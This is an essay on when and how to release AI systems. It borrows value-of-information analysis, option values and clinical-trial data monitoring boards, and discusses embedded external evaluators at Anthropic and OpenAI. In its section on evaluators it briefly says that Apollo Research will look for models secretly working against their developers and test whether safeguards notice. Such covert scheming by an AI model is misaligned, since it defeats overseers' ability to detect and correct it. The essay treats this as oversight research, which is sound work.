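Health economists define the value of information as how much better a decision is likely to turn out if someone gathers more evidence first. In *Bayesian Approaches to the Value of Information*, Claxton (1999) proposed that drug regulators use this measure to decide when to stop asking for trials, requiring more evidence only while it is likely to be worth more than it costs. Regulators tend to demand the same standard of evidence for every drug, regardless of what they already know, how many patients could benefit and what a trial would cost. Claxton calls this arbitrary.

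Even perfect evidence is worth at most the chance that today's decision is wrong multiplied by the harm that would follow. A study that would cost more than that isn't worth running. If a study could cost less, the regulator works out how much a real, imperfect study of each possible size would help, subtracts its cost, and picks the size with the largest net benefit.

Claxton tried this on four invented treatments with the same expected benefit and the same price. When little was known about the treatment and 5,000 patients a year could use it, the best trial had 2,129 patients. With better existing evidence and 1,000 patients a year, the best trial had 609. Raising the cost of that trial by $1,000 per patient made it not worth running at all, so the regulator should decide on the evidence it already had. (These figures value a unit of health at $50,000.)

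One trial can inform the treatment of every later patient, so a system that millions will use justifies far more testing than one for a handful of clinics. But with millions waiting, each month of delay also leaves more people without any benefit the system offers. A large market is therefore a good reason to spend more on testing, though not necessarily to take longer over it.

### A worked example

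Suppose an AI system would save 100 lives a year but has a 1 per cent chance of containing a hidden flaw that would kill 50,000 people. On average the flaw costs 500 lives. The developer can repair it if testers find it in time, and has three options for the coming year:

- It can release the system to everyone. This saves 100 lives and costs an expected 500, for a total of −400.
- It can spend the year on laboratory tests that find half of such flaws. Nobody benefits that year, and half of the expected deaths remain, so the total is −250.
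- It can release the system at a tenth of full scale, which saves 10 lives and finds 90 per cent of such flaws. If the flaw exists, it kills 5,000 people during the pilot, an expected cost of 50. In one case out of ten the testers miss it, and it kills the other 45,000 after full release, an expected cost of 45. The total is 10 − 50 − 45 = −85.

The totals are negative because they include only one year of benefits but all the harm the flaw could ever do. Later benefits are the same for all three options and would eventually outweigh the harm. After the pilot, a single year at full scale is enough to make releasing the system better than never releasing it.

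The ranking changes if the flaw does its full damage no matter how few people use the system. For example, the flaw might let a single malicious user extract instructions for making a dangerous virus and start an epidemic.

| Option for the first year | Total if harm grows with use | Total if harm is the same at any scale |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | −400 | −400 |
| Laboratory testing | −250 | −250 |
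| Release at 10% scale | −85 | −490 |

If harm does not grow with exposure, a pilot that delivers a tenth of the benefit still carries the whole risk, which makes it worse than releasing to everyone. Laboratory testing is best in that case, provided the laboratory can contain the system. A small release helps only where harm grows with exposure and the release reveals that harm in time. A one-year pilot would find few flaws whose effects take five years to appear.

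We can use the same figures to work out when to stop testing. If each year of laboratory testing finds half of the remaining flaws, the first year prevents an expected 250 deaths and the second prevents 125. Each year of delay loses 100 lives that the system would have saved, so both years are worthwhile. A third year would prevent only about 62 deaths, so if laboratory testing is the only kind available, the developer should release the system after two years. Even a perfect test would prevent only 500 expected deaths, which is the number of lives the system would save in five years.

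The result depends heavily on the 1 per cent chance that the design contains a flaw of some other kind, which nobody can measure directly. By the rule of three, a long run of tests without a failure puts an upper bound on the failure rate in similar use, but it doesn't give the chance of such a flaw. If that chance were 0.1 per cent, immediate release would be the best of the three options in the case where harm grows with use, with a total of +50 against about zero for the pilot. People who disagree about releasing the system may therefore agree on all the arithmetic except this number.

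However, one of the two possible errors is much worse than the other. Running a pilot when the chance is really 0.1 per cent loses about 50 more lives than releasing to everyone, whereas releasing to everyone when it is really 1 per cent loses 315 more than a pilot. Someone who can't tell which figure is right should therefore choose the pilot on expected benefit alone.

Companies face a similar choice when they adopt AI. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026), who works for an investment firm, models a company that can deploy a system, pilot it or wait. The pilot beats waiting only if what the company learns is worth more than the pilot costs, so uncertainty alone doesn't justify one. Tewari also finds that faster progress in AI can be a reason to delay full deployment, because a system installed today may gain little from next year's improvements. The model is about profit, but a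 hospital that expects a much better X-ray system next year has the same kind of reason to delay.

### Keeping the option to change course

It may be better to wait even when the expected benefit is already positive. *Incorporating Option Values Into the Economic Evaluation of Health Care Technologies* (Palmer and Smith, 1999) gives an example. A technology costs 4,500 to install. It has a 40 per cent chance of yielding benefits worth 400 a year indefinitely and a 60 per cent chance of yielding 200 a year. With future benefits discounted at 5 per cent a year, installing it now is worth 1,100 on average, after subtracting the installation cost. If the buyer instead waits a year, learns which case is true and installs it only in the good one, the average rises to 1,333, so the option value of waiting is 233.

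Palmer and Smith calculate that if the technology's estimated value keeps changing, typically by about 10 per cent a year, benefits should exceed costs by 37 per cent before anyone commits. A health service that normally pays up to £20,000 for a year of healthy life should then pay no more than about £14,600.

All of this assumes the buyer can't get the money back. If the supplier offered a full refund after a year, installing the technology now would be worth about 1,386, and waiting would lose its advantage. Rolling back an AI system works like the refund. A hospital can switch off an AI system that reads X-rays in a minute, but that won't restore skills its radiologists have lost from relying on it. A developer that has let anyone download a model can't take it back. Palmer and Smith point out that even a cheap screening programme may be hard to withdraw once patients expect it.

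The example also assumes that the truth will become known by itself within a year. This may hold for the price of a drug, but evidence about an AI system often comes only from people using it.

### Approving a system while the evidence comes in

Health services have two options between approving a treatment outright and rejecting it. Under "approval with research", patients can get the treatment while researchers continue to study it. Under "only in research", patients can get it only by joining a study. Since 2005, Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, has paid for some treatments only for patients who join a study, according to *Research Derived From Medicare’s Coverage With Evidence Development Program*.

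*A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2016) shows that a health service should sometimes restrict a promising treatment to research rather than approve it while research continues. Once everyone can get a treatment, patients have little reason to join a trial that might deny it to them, and the manufacturer has little reason to pay for one. The health service should restrict the treatment if future patients would lose more from the missing evidence than today's patients would gain from early access. It may also do so if approval would commit money it couldn't recover.

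The opposite case, where some evidence can come only from wide use, is rarer. Evidence about rare side effects may be an example. Claxton and colleagues would then approve a treatment that looks like slightly poor value if the knowledge gained is worth more than the expected loss. This could apply to an AI system when the remaining uncertainty is about rare faults, but only if those faults do limited harm before anyone notices them.

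The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England, has used both approaches for AI. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to analyse chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer* (2023) covers 13 products for patients whom GPs have sent for an X-ray. NICE found no evidence on whether the software helps clinicians read these patients' X-rays more accurately, and recommended more research before hospitals relied on it. Hospitals already using it could continue if they evaluated the results and a clinician still reviewed the X-rays. A few months later, *UK's NICE easing into artificial intelligence for stroke* (McCarty, 2024) reported that NICE had endorsed two AI systems for diagnosing strokes on condition that the companies collect more evidence. NICE makes such conditional recommendations for a fixed period and then reassesses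 them.

The caution about X-rays now looks partly justified. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which AI moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue. According to Clinical Services Journal's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*, the trial covered 93,326 X-rays, and radiologists' reports took 34 hours with AI and 47 without. But patients with cancer still waited 44 days for a diagnosis, against 46 without AI, a difference that could easily be chance. The delays came later, in booking scans and appointments, so a hospital that had bought the software to speed up diagnosis would have wasted its money.

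The trial didn't test whether AI could help doctors find cancers they would otherwise miss. In 53 patients who turned out to have cancer, the AI had flagged the X-ray but the radiologist's report had not. These patients typically waited 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both had flagged a problem. Caution about using the AI may have harmed some of them. But the AI's results differed from the radiologists' on 30 per cent of all the X-rays, so a hospital that ordered a scan after every disagreement would soon need more scans than its scanners could handle.

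### How bad is the alternative?

People dying of an untreatable disease lose more by waiting than people with a mild one. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat took this into account in working out how strict the American drug regulator should be. By convention, a drug that does nothing has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing a trial. They used data on the burden of each disease to weigh the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one, and calculated the chance that would do the least harm overall. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, it was between about 24 and 28 per cent. For prostate cancer, which is usually much slower, it was between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent, stricter than the convention.

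High stakes can be a reason to release an AI system earlier if people are already dying, which goes against the common instinct to demand the most evidence where the stakes are highest. But a system that might itself cause a catastrophe still needs strong evidence of safety, even when the disease is severe. Approving drugs on weak evidence can also make it harder to find out later which ones work.

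The RotaShield vaccine shows how much the alternative matters. It protected infants against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea, and American regulators approved it in 1998. In the trials, 5 of about 10,000 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the intestine slides into another, compared with 1 of about 4,600 infants given a placebo. The difference could easily have been chance. After approval, doctors reported more cases. Officials suspended the vaccine in July 1999, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October. Later estimates put the risk at roughly one infant in 10,000.

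That decision was reasonable in the United States, where rotavirus killed only a few dozen children a year because hospitals could treat the dehydration. Vaccinating every newborn would have caused about 400 obstructions a year, and some of those infants would have needed surgery.

The balance was very different in poor countries. In 2003 Umesh Parashar and colleagues estimated that rotavirus killed 440,000 children a year, mostly in those countries, or about 34 of every 10,000 children born worldwide. Even if the vaccine had prevented only half of those deaths, and every obstruction it caused had been fatal, it would have saved 17 children for each one it killed. Charles Weijer, whose defence of equipoise is discussed above, argued in the *BMJ* in 2000 that the benefits might outweigh the risks for children in developing countries. But few governments wanted to use a vaccine that the United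 States had rejected.

Two successor vaccines, RotaTeq and Rotarix, each went through a trial of more than 60,000 infants. About half got the vaccine, close to the 30,000 that the rule of three suggests for a risk of 1 in 10,000. Because some unvaccinated infants also develop the obstruction, the researchers had to compare two groups instead of waiting for a first case. Neither trial found an increased risk, but later monitoring found that both vaccines cause the obstruction in a few infants per 100,000.

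The trial results appeared in January 2006, a little over six years after RotaShield's withdrawal. At Parashar's rate, rotavirus killed about 2.7 million children in that time. RotaShield could not have saved most of them, since new vaccines reach poor countries slowly and rotavirus vaccines work less well there. But preventing even a tenth of the deaths would have saved about 270,000 children. The large trials were worth running because they produced safer vaccines that parents everywhere could accept. Poorer countries could have used RotaShield while they waited for the results, and the argument that they should have had it seems right.

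A regulator in a rich country can therefore end up deciding for places where the alternative is much worse. The same could happen with an AI system for reading X-rays if American or European hospitals turned it down and the company then abandoned it, even though clinics with no radiologist needed it more.

### Cars that are only slightly safer

*The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compares releasing self-driving cars when they are slightly safer than the average driver with waiting until they are nearly perfect. RAND summarises the results in *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017). In the first scenario, Americans can buy the cars in 2020, when they are 10 per cent safer than the average driver. The cars become about 90 per cent safer by 2035, account for 80 per cent of all driving after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In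 the second, regulators hold the cars back until 2040. Buyers trust them more, and the cars reach the same share of driving in 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions about self-driving cars. Early release saved more lives in the short term in most of them and in the long term in all of them. Because the scenarios share a structure, their agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds. RAND explains that the model only calculates how many people would die under the user's assumptions, and doesn't predict how fast the cars will spread or improve.

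The most important assumption is that cars improve by driving on public roads. In the early-release scenario, they are nearly perfect by 2035, five years before regulators in the cautious scenario allow sales. If developers could make the same progress with small test fleets and simulators, waiting would do far less harm. Waymo's experience partly supports both views. Its cars built up a strong record on city streets through gradual expansion, but they still drove into construction zones after a year of carrying passengers on freeways.

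There is also no accepted way to tell when a car has become 10 per cent safer, as RAND acknowledges. By Kalra's earlier calculations, showing such a small reduction in deaths would take many billions of miles of driving. In practice, a regulator who adopted the early-release rule would therefore have to release cars that might be somewhat less safe than human drivers.

Smooth trends in average safety also leave out the hidden flaw in the worked example, such as a bad update that reaches every car overnight. And people may not forgive early crashes. Kalra warned that a backlash could "grind the industry to a halt", which might cost the most lives of all, and thought the right time for release was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. (Kalra's husband had co-founded a self-driving vehicle company, which RAND disclosed, adding that he had no influence on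 the research.)

### Surgery for everyone

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) applies the same kind of reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient might die during surgery but will die without it. Bostrom rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, in which a player risks death for nothing. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might find cures for ageing and disease.

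Bostrom's simplest model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If a successful launch kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. A launch with probability *x* of killing everyone therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any *x* below 97 per cent.

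This figure depends heavily on the assumptions and is not a recommendation. If a successful launch added only 20 years of life, the limit would fall to 33 per cent. If people also valued each future year 3 per cent less than the one before, it would be about 15 per cent.

Bostrom's later models calculate how long to wait, given that safety research could reduce the risk in the meantime. With 40 years left on average, people have about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying in a given year. If the risk from launching today were 20 per cent, waiting a year would be worthwhile only if it brought the risk below about 18 per cent. It makes sense to launch early if safety progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because a short wait is enough. But if the risk is extremely high and hardly falling, it is best never to launch.

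In many of these models, it is best to develop the technology quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause comes at that stage because researchers can learn much more once they have the actual system to study. When Bostrom adds safety tests to the model, the best plan becomes a rule instead of a fixed date. Developers launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could backfire, for example by moving the work to less careful developers or to the military.

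In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the paper expected people to use its surgery comparison as a vague case for speed, although the calculation behind it assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. The reply was that the paper deliberately studies one moral view, which counts only the interests of people alive today, and doesn't claim that this view is correct.

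That restriction matters a great deal, because a failed launch would kill everyone alive and also prevent every future generation, while a failed surgery kills only the patient. Bostrom notes that if future generations count too, even very long delays could be worthwhile when they lower the risk of extinction. Patients also choose surgery for themselves, but a company that launched a superintelligence would be choosing for eight billion people, many of them young and healthy enough to prefer to wait.

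Bostrom is partly answering *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban because they think disaster is almost certain. Much of this dispute is therefore about the size of the risk and how fast research can reduce it, as with the 1 per cent in the worked example. A smaller release also wouldn't reduce the harm of extinction. Launching a system that could cause it at a tenth of full scale could carry the whole risk, so the evidence would have to come from studying the system in containment first.

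## Who should see the data and decide?

When a company studies a dangerous system in containment, its own staff are usually the only people who see the evidence, and the company wants to release the system. Drug companies are in a similar position. If a drug company could see its trial's results as they came in, it could stop the trial when chance made the drug look effective and announce a success. In many trials, an independent data monitoring board therefore reviews the interim results instead of the company.

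### How a data monitoring board works

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published guidance on these boards in 2006. The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) is a draft meant to replace it. Both make recommendations that aren't legally binding.

The trial's sponsor, usually a drug company or a research institute, sets up the board and chooses its members. Under the 2006 guidance, a board can have as few as three members. It should include doctors who know the disease and at least one statistician who understands interim analyses. Some boards add an ethicist or someone who can speak for patients. Members shouldn't have a serious financial interest in the result or enroll patients in the trial, although the sponsor usually pays them for their time.

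Before the trial begins, the board and the sponsor agree on a charter that specifies how often the board will meet, who may attend, which stopping boundaries the board will use and how it will pass on its advice.

Board meetings have an open and a closed session. In the open session, the sponsor's staff can discuss matters such as slow recruitment or missing records. They then leave, and in the closed session the board compares how patients in each group are doing. Hogan Lovells' *How to use a data monitoring committee in clinical trials* notes that the board is often the only group that sees these comparisons during the trial. Under the draft guidance, boards should keep separate minutes for the two sessions, and the FDA can ask for both sets once the trial is over.

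The sponsor normally hears only the board's recommendation, which is usually to continue as planned. If the investigators knew the new treatment was ahead, they might stop enrolling patients or be more generous in judging the patients who got it. A board also partly answers Freedman's complaint about doctors who avoid the results, because somebody qualified reads them and can report a problem.

The board advises the sponsor but doesn't make the final decision. Its main responsibility, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees* (2024), is to recommend whether to continue, modify or stop the trial. E9, the International Council for Harmonisation's 1998 guideline on trial statistics, gives boards the same advisory role. It also says that if the sponsor has representatives on the board, their role should be clear, including whether they can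 vote.

A data monitoring board can't halt a trial, but a sponsor would find it hard to ignore a board that had found serious harm. According to Hogan Lovells, the draft asks sponsors to check whether they must report the reason for a board's recommendation. Much of the board's influence comes from the FDA and the ethics committee that approved the trial, because either can suspend it.

Data monitoring boards used to be typical only in trials for diseases that often kill or disable people, but their use has since spread (Al-Faruque, 2024, *FDA issues new draft guidance on data monitoring committees*). Baas and colleagues cite a review of 1,772 randomised trials published in leading journals before 2005. Only 576 of them, about a third, used a board or interim analyses. The figure is old, and it combines trials that had a board with trials whose researchers looked at the data themselves.

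Trials of medical AI can have boards too. SPIRIT-AI, a 2020 guideline for writing their protocols, keeps the general rule that a protocol should describe the board or explain why the trial doesn't need one. The early safety analysis in the Swedish mammography trial was the kind of check a board makes. Developers usually release general-purpose models without a trial, so a board would have no comparison to monitor unless the developer designed one.

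### When may a board depart from the plan?

Nobody can write a rule in advance for every situation a board might face. A stopping boundary covers one endpoint, but the board also sees side effects, late reports and news from other trials. The CAST board, for example, chose to continue when the figures would have crossed its harm boundary.

In 2026, statisticians debated how much freedom a board should have. Baas and colleagues had defended adaptive trials, in which researchers decide beforehand how the design will change as results arrive. The International Council for Harmonisation's draft E20 guideline uses the same definition. Colin Begg, Stephen Senn and Janet Wittes each wrote a commentary. Baas and colleagues report that Begg objected that such plans would leave a trial "set in stone", and that Wittes worried about how much complexity a board can handle.

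They replied that a board has two jobs. If something unforeseen happens, it must use its judgement. If the plan already covers the situation, for example by sending more patients to the treatment that is ahead, the board should check that patients are safe and that the researchers are following the plan. It shouldn't reconsider the statistics partway through the trial. A board that departs from the plan without a clear safety reason can raise the chance of a false positive and leave regulators with results they can't interpret.

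That danger depends on how the board departs from the plan. Declaring a benefit before the results reach the boundary makes a false positive more likely. Stopping a trial because of an unexpected harm doesn't, and neither does continuing past a benefit boundary to learn about side effects. So there is a good case for holding boards strictly to the plan before they declare success, and for giving them more freedom when they are being cautious. But if a trial continues past a benefit boundary, some patients keep getting the worse treatment.

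Wittes's worry also has some support from the FDA. In some adaptive trials, a separate committee carries out the planned changes. According to Citeline's *Data Monitoring Committees Can Support Certain Adaptive Design Trials, US FDA Says*, the FDA's draft guidance suggests that a data monitoring board should do this work only when the design is relatively simple.

Suppose the rule for a trial of an X-ray system is that the trial will expand to ten more hospitals if the system finds at least as many cases of pneumonia as the doctors do. The system passes, but the board notices that it missed four collapsed lungs, all on images from one make of scanner. Although the rule doesn't mention collapsed lungs or scanners, the board should keep the system out of hospitals that use that make until someone finds the cause. If the system had narrowly failed on pneumonia and the board had expanded the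 trial anyway because the system seemed promising, that would be the kind of departure Baas and colleagues warn against.

### The outsiders who work inside AI companies

The nearest thing AI companies have to a data monitoring board is a team of embedded evaluators, who belong to an outside organisation but work inside the company. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give such a team "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared it to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar promise.

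Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and desks. Anthropic says it can't veto what METR publishes. It can remove certain categories of information, such as customer data and details of how its models are built, but METR may tell the public whether it thinks a removal was justified.

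OpenAI named four organisations a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. As quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, their tasks are quite different:

- Apollo Research will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers, and check whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and expects to test the company's monitoring as well.
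- Transluce will examine the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail, so it is the table's example for OpenAI.

| | Data monitoring board | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
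|---|---|---|---|
| Who lets it in | The sponsor | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each person |
| What it sees | All the trial's results, by group | Internal tools and information, much as Anthropic's own risk staff do | A handful of models, selected tests and records; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Who pays | Usually the sponsor | METR took no payment for its first assessment, only free use of models | No payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
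| What it may publish | Normally nothing during the trial | Its own reports, after redactions | Its own report, after redactions, with no results on internal-only models |
| Can it stop anything? | No, it advises the sponsor | The announced terms give it no such power | The published terms give it no such power |

The AI evaluators look more independent than a typical trial board in how they are paid, but they are in a weaker position on access to data. In a trial, the board knows how the treatments compare and the sponsor doesn't. An AI developer knows everything the evaluators know and a great deal more, and it chooses much of what they see.

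Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, made a similar complaint about the whole programme in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to staff, and none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

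Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain its own limits as an essential part of the deal. This safeguard is useful because readers can at least see where evidence is missing.

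The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, may add a third group of outsiders. Anthropic describes the pledge as a commitment to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its four assessors as fulfilling the accord, so the auditors may not be a new group.

### How independent are they?

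A board member who owned shares in the drug company would have an obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic likewise says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, and OpenAI's rules cover disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. But other ties are harder to rule out.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to step aside. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away.

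Goodfire's position is awkward too. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. He thinks Goodfire's work looks more like a contract job than an independent assessment, but he still welcomes it.

The field is small, and most people who understand these systems have worked, or would like to work, with the few companies that build them. Medicine has this problem in rare diseases, where every specialist may know the investigators. Excluding everyone with a connection could leave an independent panel that can't follow the evidence. It seems more realistic to have members disclose their ties and to keep those with close ties in the minority.

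METR's behaviour so far gives some reason to trust it. In November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. The report opened by disclosing that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably have disclosed this less prominently.

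### Can anyone stop a release?

None of the terms that Anthropic, OpenAI and Transluce have announced lets an evaluator halt a release, and the accord's pledge, as Anthropic describes it, doesn't mention such a power. A data monitoring board can't halt a clinical trial on its own either, but an AI company that ignored its evaluators would not have to answer to an ethics committee, as a trial sponsor would. Whether any government could intervene depends on rules that are still changing.

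OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how much power the law should give the government over releases. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that a federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, should test the most capable models before release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the agency couldn't block a release under this plan, and that a developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore be almost meaningless if the agency were understaffed. Eight days later Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

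For now, evaluators mostly have to rely on publicity, which can work. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had read the private version of the same report, which was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and that the company thought a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Nobody outside the company could have noticed the difference without seeing the private report.

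Publishing findings takes time, however. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks on the November assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A developer can release several versions of a model in that time. OpenAI also wants assessors to allow time for problems to be fixed before publishing, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. That delay is sensible for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but it is harder to defend when the finding bears on whether people should be using the system.

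Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) accepts that such programmes may achieve little if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions. A company could give the findings more influence, without a new law, by adapting the stopping boundary used in clinical trials. Before an assessment began, it would publish which findings would make it delay or withdraw a system. The evaluators would still only advise, but anyone could see whether the company had kept its word.

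### Whose disagreement counts when the evidence is secret?

Equipoise depends on what informed experts think. When a drug trial ends, its results normally appear in a journal, where thousands of doctors can read and debate them. If most of the evidence about an AI system stays inside the company, the only informed experts are its own staff and the few outsiders it gives access.

The November assessment shows how small that group can be. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. This looks like the reasonable uncertainty that equipoise describes, but no other experts can examine the evidence and form their own view.

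Liam Byrne, who chairs the business and science committee of Britain's House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the full report. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), the company's head in the UK and Ireland, refused because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee.

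Byrne is right about that distinction. Drug companies have trade secrets too, and regulators read them in confidence. A confidential copy could leak, and a committee of politicians may not be the best reader of technical evidence, so the readers should be chosen carefully. Khan suggests that developers file an unredacted version of their safety reports with a regulator, and that someone other than the developer settle disputes over redactions. Transluce's full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee oversees the company but is still part of the same organisation.

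A developer's own staff belong in the expert community, since they often understand the system best. But their agreement alone shouldn't settle whether it is better than the comparator, just as a drug company's scientists alone couldn't settle it for a new drug. Before a company says that experts agree its system is better, it should show the evidence to enough outsiders to make their agreement meaningful. If it keeps the evidence secret, everyone else should treat the question as open, and people should use the system only under conditions likely to produce evidence that others can check, which would place some of the burden of secrecy on the company.

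### What affected people should decide

Experts can estimate what a system will do, but they have no special authority to decide which results are acceptable. Suppose an X-ray system would catch 30 more cases of pneumonia in every 10,000 patients but miss two more collapsed lungs. Statisticians can say how reliable those figures are. Judging the trade-off also requires deciding how much each outcome matters, and the patients have the strongest claim to be asked about that.

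Researchers should consult patients before the trial, when choosing the endpoint and the amount of harm that would stop the trial. A patient who joins the board halfway through can only comment on choices that other people have made. But researchers should not ask patients to vote on whether a difference is due to chance.

Affected people also want different things. A patient whose clinic has no radiologist may want the system right away, while one at a teaching hospital may see no reason to hurry, so a single patient representative can't speak for both. Passengers and pedestrians could also disagree about self-driving cars, and most pedestrians will never hear about the meeting where the decision is made. An elected body that has seen the evidence is probably a better judge of risks to bystanders than a panel of volunteers.

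### Should the developer decide?

There is a serious case for leaving the decision with the developer. It knows the system better than any outsider, and it can switch off a faulty version within minutes, whereas a committee may need a week to schedule a meeting. If the system hurts people, the developer may have to pay compensation. An outside reviewer loses no money from a mistake in either direction, and may be too cautious, since people will blame a reviewer who approved a harmful system much more readily than one who delayed a good one.

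Liability is weaker protection than it sounds. A person who was harmed has to show that the system caused the harm, which is difficult if the company holds the evidence. A catastrophe could also do far more damage than the company could pay for, and liability gives it no financial reason to prevent damage beyond that point. Khan notes that OpenAI's proposal supports liability for severe harms but only as a general principle, leaving lawmakers to turn it into a usable rule.

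Competition has the opposite effect from liability. A developer that waits another six months may lose its customers to one that doesn't. Byrne thought Anthropic's reason for withholding the METR report reinforced concerns that companies put competition ahead of public safety. That may be unfair to Anthropic, since the withheld details could also have helped less careful developers. But outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more.

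Expertise can also mislead. The CAST investigators knew their drugs well, but the data monitoring board, not the investigators, asked for a harm boundary. The board's members didn't need to know more about the heart than the investigators did to ask whether the drugs might be dangerous, because they had less invested in the answer.

A developer should always be free to pause its own system without anyone's permission, and should do so at once if it finds a dangerous fault. But before it gives a disputed and potentially harmful system to many more people, it should need the agreement of a reviewer who has seen the evidence and doesn't profit from the release. The reviewer could be wrong, and people may suffer while waiting for the system, so a refusal should come with reasons and a date for reviewing the decision.

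Governments would still have to decide who that outsider should be. OpenAI's plan relies on an industry of private assessors that would have to grow almost from nothing. Khan observes that because there are only about five leading developers, a government team might be faster to set up and more independent. The team would need staff who understand the models and access to the models themselves, and the companies now have most of both.

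## Does the test work for general-purpose AI models?

Even a well-staffed government team would need a clear question to answer. For the X-ray system, the team could ask whether patients are better off with the system or with the doctor on duty. For a general-purpose model, there is no single pair of options to compare, because people use it for almost everything.

A general-purpose model may be much better than the alternative at fixing a programmer's code, slightly worse at explaining a patient's diagnosis, and dangerously good at writing a fraudster's phishing emails. Averaging these results would not make sense, because saving a programmer an hour doesn't compensate the victim of a fraud.

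The comparator also changes with the user. The programmer would otherwise use last year's model, the patient might ask nobody, and the fraudster might use a rival company's model. Developers sometimes judge danger by comparing their model with its rivals. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company treat the added risk of a release as probably low if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. This is reasonable for one release but becomes dangerous when repeated. If twenty releases in a row each raised the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, each would look acceptable compared with the one before, but together they would raise it by 2 points.

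Experts have no agreed endpoint for general-purpose models either. In the mammography trial, they could disagree about whether to count interval cancers or deaths, but both concern the same disease. For a language model, one expert might count the hours of work it saves and another the successful scams it helps with.

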